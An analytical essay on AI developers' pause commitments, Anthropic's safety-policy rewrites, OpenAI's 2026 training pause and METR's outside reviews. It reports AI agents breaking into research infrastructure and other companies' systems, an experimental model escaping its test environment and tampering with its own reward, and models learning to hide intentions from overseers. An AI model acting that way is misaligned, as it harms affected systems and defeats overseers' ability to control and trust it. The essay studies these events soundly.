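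The 2023 clause describes something close to a war, while the 2024 clause describes ordinary competition. In the example above, suppose the doubter would use either clause whenever it could. If the 2023 emergency had a 2% chance of arising, the doubter's expected cost would fall only from $21.6 billion to $21.2 billion. If there were an 80% chance that some rival would reach the threshold with weaker safeguards, as in the 2024 clause, the cost would fall to $4.3 billion. The doubter gains $5 billion from being believed, so it would then make the same promise as the optimist.

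Few people seem to have noticed. Williams and Freund write that many readers thought the pause commitment was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

### The threshold nearest to automated alignment

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. A model would reach the lower threshold when it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and the higher one when it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. At the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from models pursuing their own goals and explained how the company had reduced those risks to an acceptable level.

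The affirmative case was the closest Anthropic came to a binding bet on automated alignment. Leike's argument for automation relies on a model that can do alignment research and that people can trust to do it. A developer that expects to have such a model should also expect that it can make a good case that its research models are safe.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower threshold. It admitted that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like, so it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the lower threshold, and with it the duty to write an affirmative case.

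The timing looks bad, although Anthropic still assesses the risk. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which has to cover the danger from misaligned models and explain why the benefits justify it. But it no longer has to show that it has made the risk acceptable. Under the new policy it can report a high risk and carry on, though its board and the trust that helps oversee it must approve if the argument relies heavily on what rivals are doing. Making a "strong argument" that AI systems will not cause a catastrophe is now only a recommendation to the whole industry.

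### Two years of progress in one

Version 3.0 has a single AI-research threshold, which a model reaches if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Anthropic had already used this test for the higher of the two old thresholds. It has since revised the threshold's definition twice.

In April Anthropic specified that the threshold referred to progress in AI's overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model in the autumn rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, while the company's benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate. If the threshold had meant doubled productivity, Anthropic would have crossed it long before, by its own staff's estimates.

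Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, defines two ways to reach the threshold. Models reach it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also reach it if progress doubles compared with the fastest extended rate Anthropic saw before AI contributed much, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and the trend points to further acceleration. Doubling compounds, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

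The July revision also excludes cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate but AI tools restored it, AI would be doubling the pace of research, yet Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed. Anthropic's reason is that a steady trend will probably stay steady. That makes sense for detecting runaway self-improvement but less sense for alignment, because AI could take over most of the research, and people could lose the ability to check it, while the overall pace stayed the same.

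### What Anthropic still promises

Anthropic moved its remaining promises to delay into an appendix about competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI-research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and to delay as needed until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
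| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed the competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

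These promises don't cover the case in which several developers are close in capability and at least one is careless. Anthropic expects this case, and its whole argument for the rewrite depends on it.

Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads has some value as a signal. The delay ends when the lead does, so a company four months ahead risks losing at most four months. A developer confident in its alignment research would expect to need little of that time. But Anthropic itself judges whether it has a lead, and it needs "clear evidence" before the promise applies.

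In April Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This addition is cheap talk, because any developer can consider pausing without giving anything up.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic mainly argues that one company cannot lower the world's risk by stopping alone. If careful developers pause while others continue, it says, the least careful set the pace, and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

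The company also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials with real materials took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. Some of the safeguards it had in mind for the higher levels may also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which found that nobody can yet secure a model against the most capable states. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

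Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued, in Williams and Freund's summary, that if crossing a threshold brings very expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed it. The public then gets a misleading picture of the risk.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". That is a fair description of the old policy's drawback, but a promise that doesn't bind its maker is very weak evidence of what the maker believes.

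### Which arguments survive

Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, but they argue that a pause "would have been a credible signal" that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and that it might have pushed others to act. A Risk Report that finds unacceptable danger and then justifies releasing the model anyway will not have the same effect.

The disagreement is about how likely a pause by Anthropic is to change what others do. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% if Anthropic stays at the frontier with imperfect safeguards, 8% if it stops and a less careful rival leads, and 2% if its pause prompts governments and rivals to act. Pausing is then safer only if the chance of such a response is above 50%. Nobody knows the real figures. Anthropic's argument holds only if the chance of such a response is fairly small, which was a reasonable guess in February, when,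 by Anthropic's account, the US government was prioritizing competitiveness.

Even so, the argument from competition justifies less than Anthropic used it to justify. The company conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and the 2024 escape clause would already have covered that situation. Competition also doesn't explain why Anthropic had to give up the affirmative case. Writing a safety argument takes staff time, but it wouldn't set the company back months against its competitors unless the company expected the safety argument to fail.

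Karnofsky's point about incentives is sound wherever a company judges its own thresholds, but it supports giving the judgement to someone else at least as much as it supports removing the penalty. Later events also suggest that removing the penalty was not enough. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that report was less certain, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible.

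METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and read its evidence as showing that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. In a November 5 post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

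Anthropic may have been honest throughout, since an estimate just under 2 is below the threshold. But the public still did not get a clear answer, even though crossing the threshold no longer obliges Anthropic to pause, only to take steps such as submitting a heavily redacted report for outside review. The vagueness of the measure was probably always a bigger obstacle to a clear answer than the fear of a pause.

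In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argues that people had relied on them. He says breaking them makes it harder for anyone to trust the company, and harder for companies and governments to coordinate.

This criticism holds up best, because it applies even if every reason for the rewrite was good. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. Nothing shows how many of them had the pause in mind. But to the extent that the promise helped with hiring or reputation, Anthropic benefited for more than two years and then cancelled the promise before having to keep it. Outsiders should now consider any developer less likely to keep a promise that it can rewrite by itself.

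GovAI's point about the lost signal holds only partly. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so for them the old promise was never strong evidence. They also conclude that an honest retreat was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not have honoured, and I see no good counterargument. They suggest other unilateral promises that Anthropic could have made without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for safety goals.

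They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done some of this. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for giving the government power to block dangerous releases. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by January 15, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). But in the autumn Anthropic privately circulated a weaker federal bill, which counts against it.

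The rewrite is weaker evidence of Anthropic's views on automated alignment than one might expect. The old policy required Anthropic to pause if any required safeguard was late, and the safeguard Anthropic described as impossible was security against states. A company could be sure that AI would solve alignment and still refuse to promise a pause if it couldn't keep foreign intelligence services out. Of the changes, only the removal of the affirmative case bears directly on alignment.

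### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic with broadly similar frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has the firmer wording. At the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is only a twofold speed-up, so OpenAI's halt would come much later.

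OpenAI's escape clause lets it relax its own requirements if it can confirm that another developer has released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's was in 2024, though OpenAI still decides for itself whether it has met them.

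The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework committed the company to less. When a model came close to a dangerous capability, the company would draw up a response plan, which might include pausing development or release. The company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic reached much the same position a year later. Google DeepMind lost less credibility because it had never led anyone to expect a pause.

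OpenAI made a broader promise on November 30, 2026, when it declared that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to commit to the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that the declaration has no numerical threshold, timeline or means of enforcement.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In June 2026 Anthropic made a promise that depends on what others do. In an essay on AI self-improvement, it argued that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Quartz describes the proposal as a mechanism for leading developers and governments to slow down together. Anthropic expected to slow down if the others verifiably did. Tech Trenches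 called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival will always refuse.

The sceptic has a point about what the promise costs. Suppose a ruthless developer would gain $50 billion by racing ahead while everyone else slowed down, and would give that up by keeping its word. If it has five rivals, each with an independent 40% chance of slowing down, all five will do so about 1% of the time, and the promise costs it roughly $0.5 billion on average. If being believed is worth $2 billion, it will promise. If each rival's chance rises to 70%, all five slow down about 17% of the time, and the expected cost rises to $8.4 billion, so the developer should refuse.

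A conditional promise reveals little about a company's sincerity while nobody expects the condition to hold, and more as a joint slowdown becomes likely. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump opposed it. But companies give up nothing by supporting a call. A system for verifying a slowdown would make conditional promises more revealing, because the condition would be easier to satisfy and insincere promises would be riskier.

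Such a promise can reveal restraint. It separates developers that would take advantage of their rivals' caution from those that would not, but either kind might believe in automated alignment. Anthropic said it wanted the option so that society and alignment research could keep up. In saying so, it admitted that alignment research might not keep up on its own, even with AI doing much of it.

Since then Anthropic has also delayed its next model by six weeks without waiting for other developers to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Amodei called the delay proactive and not a response to any incident. The delay shows that competition does not rule out a short unilateral pause, which weakens the case for dropping every unilateral promise. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay after seeing the circumstances, whereas a promise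 has to be made before they are known. Amodei's November essay rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but says of building AI safely that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Only Anthropic can observe whether its beliefs have changed in this way.

The new waiting period is closer to a real commitment. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate us from the most dangerous capabilities. On that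 assumption, Anthropic's rule would add a total of 84 days, and the legal requirement would add 360 to 540.

The rule exempts alignment and security work, so for its first two weeks each new model can be used for alignment research but not for capability research. This gives automated alignment a small head start, but the wait ends on schedule whether or not the alignment research has achieved anything.

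### A trigger for automated alignment

A developer that believed in automated alignment could make the wait end with a result instead of a date:

> From January 1, 2028, whenever we train a model more capable than our last, we will use it only for alignment and security research until our automated alignment system passes a test. The system will run on an older model. An outside evaluator will plant twelve different hidden faults in copies of the new model, and the system must find and repair at least nine within 30 days, without human help. The evaluator alone judges the result and publishes it. If the system fails, we will stop training more capable models until it passes a new test with new faults. The evaluator may inspect our computing logs to confirm that we have stopped. We may resume early only if the evaluator finds that a rival has a more capable model and has not taken a comparable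 test, and only if we forfeit $10 billion, held in escrow, to alignment researchers outside our company. These terms bind us until January 1, 2031.

Under this trigger, training a new model starts the test whether or not anyone declares a model dangerous, so the developer gains nothing by staying silent about thresholds. The evaluator would have to decide what counts as more capable. It should also count unfinished models, because otherwise the developer could keep using a model that it never officially finished.

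The escape clause addresses the argument from competition by letting a developer leave the pause for a set fee. A developer that fears a reckless rival then knows the most it can lose, and the fee still separates believers from doubters. Suppose again that each month of pausing costs $3 billion and that being believed is worth $5 billion. An optimist who sees an 80% chance of passing, and expects to need one more month after a failure, expects to lose $0.6 billion, so it should sign. A doubter who sees a 30% chance, and expects a pause so long that it would rather pay to leave, expects to lose $7 billion, which is more than being believed is worth, so it should not sign.

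These figures are for one test. A company that trained three such models a year would face three, and even an optimist might find the total too high, so the fee should be lower if tests are frequent. Planted faults are an imperfect substitute for natural ones, but evaluators could make the planted faults more realistic by including some found in real incidents, and there have been quite a few of those in 2026.

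## The 2026 training pause and what it cost

OpenAI slowed its AI training in July and August 2026, so outsiders can now judge a pause by what a company did as well as by what it promised. The company had discovered that AI agents it was testing had broken into OpenAI's research infrastructure and other companies' systems. Over the next six weeks it stopped some training, moved other work to more secure environments and delayed a new model, Astra. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had never paused any AI development over safety before.

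### What stopped, and for how long

On July 20, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on. It then restored the service with tighter limits and checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

A second round of restrictions began on August 7, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On August 18 it disclosed the two-week pause and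 said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

Much of the company carried on as before. Smaller training runs continued, as did work on products for customers.

OpenAI restarted the largest run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still holding back some smaller experiments on September 1. It has not said when the hold began. The hold lasted at least ten days, counting from the announcement, and at most 39, counting from July 20. The large runs held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so that part of the slowdown may not have delayed the first version. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. It announced the first version on September 3, initially for selected organisations and then for other customers over the following days, as The Rundown AI noted.

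The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the breach. According to *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*, a Chinese news report by Yang, Sam Altman explained that no single event was decisive. Researchers had seen capabilities improve faster than they expected, along with "various degrees of misalignment" in unreleased models. In an August 18 post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act if "model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". This was an admission against the company's interest, because it hopes AI will help alignment research keep up.

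### Where the computing power went

On September 6 OpenAI published figures on how the Astra restrictions affected its reinforcement learning. In the week after August 7, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%. The allotment to other models rose 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. OpenAI called the total "largely unchanged" without giving a figure, but these percentages imply that it fell by about 2%.

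Let A be the number of chips that Astra-class models had before August 7, and O the number that other models had. Astra-class models lost 0.592A. Other models gained 0.172O, which equals about 85% of that loss, or 0.503A. So O is about 2.93A, and the total was about 3.93A. The other 15% of the loss, about 0.089A, was not replaced, so the total fell by about 2.3%. Because the 85% is rounded, the true fall could be anywhere from 2.1% to 2.4%.

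| For every 1,000 chips in the workloads OpenAI analysed | Before August 7 | A week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 255 | 104 | −151 |
| Other models | 745 | 873 | +128 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 | −23 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* sums this up as "the compute moved rather than stopped" and points out that this happened inside a company that wanted the restriction to work. A company that resented a restriction would presumably redirect its chips at least as quickly.

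The 2.3% is still a poor measure of what OpenAI gave up in the whole slowdown. It covers one week and one kind of training, and it starts from a level that was already low, because reinforcement learning had dropped sharply after July 20. OpenAI showed the earlier drop in a chart but gave no figure for it. If the total had already halved by August 6, for example, a week later it would have been 51% below its July level. Even the chips that stayed on Astra between July 20 and August 6 were mostly used to test the security fixes.

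Chips moved from one model to another may also do less valuable work. If an hour of computing on an older model is worth half as much to OpenAI as an hour on Astra, the loss for that week rises from 2.3% to about 14%.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the rest cost. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but named no sum. Experts cited by Forlini estimated $4–15 million, but only for the computing OpenAI used to investigate the breach. OpenAI's executives did not estimate the delay, and the company had not announced a planned release date for Astra to compare with the actual one. The delay was at most the 45 days between July 20 and September 3, and probably much shorter, since Astra would have needed testing anyway.

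OpenAI's use of the freed chips matters for judging its faith in automated alignment, because a company that trusted AI to do alignment research would have had an obvious reason to use them for that. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the secure environments first, and Yang reports that it was shifting many researchers and much computing power to alignment and monitoring. But it has not disclosed how the 17.2% increase was split between alignment and making other models more capable. A promise to pause should therefore cover what happens to the idle chips, because otherwise a developer can keep the promise and lose very little.

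### Sacrifice, repair or publicity

The argument that the slowdown was a real sacrifice rests on its timing. OpenAI was preparing to go public and competing closely with Anthropic, and Yang thought the decision might affect both the listing and the race. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. In her view, companies need to give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not wait for a fixed period.

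But OpenAI had to repair its security anyway. Even a company with no interest in alignment would have stopped some training to get loose agents out of its research infrastructure. Suppose a careful company would halt training after such a breach 95% of the time, and a careless one 70% of the time. Someone who thought OpenAI equally likely to be either should then raise the chance that it is careful from 50% to only 58%.

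The August 7 decision is better evidence. OpenAI judges for itself whether a model has reached its thresholds, so it could have waited for proof, but it applied the rule while still unsure. If a careful company would do that 90% of the time and a careless one 40%, the same observer should put the chance that OpenAI is careful at about 75%. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at the company, wrote that he was proud of "erring on the side of caution", quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

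This was also a rare case of a developer obeying its own pause trigger when that was inconvenient. But OpenAI can still change the trigger. During the slowdown it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Jakub Pachocki said some of the new protections already went further than the old text required, so the rewrite may well make the rules stricter.

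Sceptics saw the pause as a performance. Gizmodo accused OpenAI and Anthropic of giving "lip service" to guardrails while continuing development. Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the two companies seemed to be competing to look more attuned to safety without slowing enough to lose customers. OpenAI also had bad press to answer, because shortly before its August 18 announcement the Financial Times had reported that it had dissolved the team that assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied the report.

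A desire for publicity explains the announcement better than it explains the pause. OpenAI began restricting its training on July 20, but its staff first mentioned a slowdown in public in early August, at a security conference. A company that mainly wanted credit would probably have spoken up sooner, and it would have had little reason to publish the figures showing that most of the chips had moved to other models.

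Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, called the slowdown a legitimate effort and argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it. If he is right, keeping those researchers offset some of what OpenAI lost by pausing, and a company that cared only about keeping its staff would also have had a reason to pause. He also expected the length and thoroughness of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company.

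Investors may not punish a pause much either. Anthropic warned in its October share prospectus that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Yet on November 30, when Anthropic announced its six-week delay, its shares closed 15.9% higher, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), a German investors' page, lists other causes of the rise, including rumours of strong November revenue and the shares' entry into global MSCI indexes that day. Still, if investors tolerate short delays, a strategic company will find them almost as easy to accept as a sincere company will.

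Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, welcomed the pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventive controls were still missing. OpenAI has since made at least one more such decision. On September 28 it halted the rollout of an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. That is a better sign of restraint than the July shutdown if, as it appears, the company had no damaged infrastructure to repair this time.

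### Anthropic said it did not need to pause

In a 186-page Risk Report published four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic argued that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios described the companies as publicly diverging, with Anthropic, usually the more cautious of the two, now less willing to slow down.

The companies' conduct was more alike than their public statements in mid-August suggested. On August 31, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which unreleased models practise tasks, for several weeks. Nolan's article describes this more broadly, as pausing the training of unreleased models. Anthropic presented the pause as one of the changes it had made over the past month, so it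 was probably already under way when the company argued that it did not need one. The two positions are compatible, because a company can stop some kinds of practice and keep training the model.

The Risk Report gave Anthropic's position only moderate support. Its evidence ran to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic discovered only later that month that its own models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The report raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low" but with less confidence, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted, because Anthropic's models now scored too high on its best tests for the results to be informative.

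Anthropic's argument also depended on the company following its own safeguards, but the same report disclosed a serious lapse in which Anthropic failed for eleven months to run its biological-weapon filters on millions of contractors' conversations with its models. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz was still moderately reassured, because he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal all of them.

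Anthropic had slowed some of its work months earlier. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month, because it was producing new ones faster than it could check them. It found faults in more than 10% of the environments in use, and returned those to use only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic seems to have first described the freeze publicly in August, so it probably didn't order it for publicity.

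An experiment suggests the time was well spent. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did nothing as severe in the same cybersecurity simulations.

### Why a sincere optimist might keep going

A developer that believes in its safeguards has less to gain from pausing, so the sincere optimist may be the one that declines to pause. Suppose a one-month pause costs $3 billion, and the accident it might prevent would cost $100 billion. A developer with private doubts thinks the pause would cut the chance of the accident from 10% to 4%, which is worth $6 billion, so it should pause. A confident developer thinks the pause would cut the chance from 3% to 1%, which is worth $2 billion, so it should continue training.

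A lab that is optimistic about automated alignment has a further reason to keep training. It expects its next model to be a better alignment researcher than the current one, so it would see a pause in training as a delay to safety research too. It could avoid part of this delay by pausing only capability research and using the freed chips to run its best existing model on safety research. Competition is another argument for continuing, and Anthropic used it in February to justify rewriting its promise to pause.

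Anthropic's position in August doesn't count against its sincerity, but it is only weak evidence for it, because a strategic optimist would have said the same thing to avoid admitting its doubts. How a company acts as the evidence changes is more revealing. By November 30 Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security and related work, and it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, as Nolan reported. Anthropic had defended its safeguards in August, so this substantial change suggests that its confidence in them had fallen, or at least that it had come to want a wider margin of safety.

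### The first delay of Claude

Anthropic's first notable delay is a useful comparison because no breach forced it. The company trained an early version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. In a 2023 study, CSET interpreted the wait as a costly signal that Anthropic was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's launch seemed to encourage in other companies.

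Altman disputed this and complained to Toner, who co-wrote the study and sat on OpenAI's board at the time, that it criticised OpenAI's approach to safety while praising Anthropic's. She defended it as an academic analysis. The quarrel became public that November, when the board fired Altman. Toner's approval of OpenAI's 2026 pause makes it harder to dismiss her earlier judgement as partisan.

A better objection to CSET's reading is that nobody outside Anthropic knows how much the company thought it was giving up. ChatGPT's success made the delay look enormously expensive, but few people in early 2022 expected a chatbot to attract so many users so quickly. A signal is evidence of what its sender was willing to lose, so what matters is the loss Anthropic expected. It was then a young research company with no consumer business, and may not have been ready to serve the public anyway. Dario Amodei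 says that Anthropic has given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points, but he is describing his own company's record.

Even with that discount, the Claude delay is probably better evidence of restraint than OpenAI's pause. It lasted most of a year, and neither a damaged system nor a written policy required it. OpenAI's pause is much better documented, including the share of chips moved from one model to another. Anthropic also ended its wait once a rival had caught up, much as its current policy would allow.

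## What outsiders can check and what the law can punish

A promise binds a developer only if someone is likely to notice a breach and punish it. If outsiders notice half of all breaches and punish half of those, the developer is punished for one breach in four. During 2026 outsiders gained much better access to AI companies. But the fines for misleading the public about AI safety are still tiny, while misleading shareholders can cost a company far more.

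### What METR could see in 2025

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial version of the affirmative case that its policy then required for more advanced models. The report concluded that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. Sabotage here means a misaligned model acting on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by corrupting safety research or tampering with its successors' training data. Anthropic asked METR to check the argument.

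METR spent about ten weeks on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR read the unredacted report, Anthropic's internal critique of it and samples of the underlying test data, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests would reveal hidden misalignment.

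Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes out as it works. Such pressure matters because a model that loses reward for writing down bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The mistake was apparently honest, and a reader of the public version could not have found it.

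METR had much less success checking whether Anthropic's answers were true. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, and Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR managed only one interview before it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model, or publish the answers to its checklist. A confidentiality agreement also gave Anthropic the right to review METR's text before publication, although Anthropic made no changes.

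METR acknowledged at the time that it had taken many answers on trust, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. This is a serious limitation here because a review that depends on good faith will often miss a strategic developer's lies, even if it can correct a sincere developer's mistakes.

METR has since shown that it will disagree with Anthropic in public. In its March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had access to five passages that Anthropic withheld from the public, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk from automated research as "very low", but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic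 to revise the public version. Anthropic kept working with METR afterwards, which is some evidence that evaluators don't lose access for publishing critical reviews.

Publication terms have also improved. The four developers in METR's pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, had no right to approve the text, although some companies had that right under earlier arrangements. METR still warned that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

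### When Anthropic has to allow a review

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that crosses the AI-research threshold and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model crosses the threshold. The second condition is met if any one of the chief executive, the officer in charge of the policy, the board or the trust that helps oversee the company thinks the public version omits that much.

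A strategic developer could avoid a review under these rules by denying that it had crossed the threshold. In August, Anthropic judged that it had not crossed the threshold, so its policy did not require it to allow a review. It allowed one anyway, and METR's *Updates* lists October and November reviews of two sections of the August report.

The trust has also been able to request a review since April 2026, according to Anthropic, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Under the February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company only had to consult the trust about that choice. The power to request a review is an improvement because the trust can act without waiting for the company to declare a threshold crossed. But Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not requested a review of the August report, and he thought it should at least request one next time.

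Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there, and their success must not depend entirely on work from AI companies. They see everything except what Anthropic has a legal reason to withhold. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days, but they cannot stop a release. They must keep confidential information secret, including a model's cost and size, but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

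Two later changes reduce how many people can see the whole argument. Anthropic may now divide a report among several reviewers, so that no single outsider reads all of it. In February it promised to share unredacted reports with all staff who have regular clearance, but it now promises them to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest. There may be good security reasons for both changes. Williams and Freund observed that under the February policy, Anthropic's Risk Reports and Roadmap still relied largely on self-reporting, and that is still true unless someone arranges a review.

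### Evaluators inside the building

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic went well beyond its written policy by giving six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, including company laptops, office space and internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that this followed concerns that AI companies had too much influence over independent reviews because they controlled both the information and what evaluators could publish.

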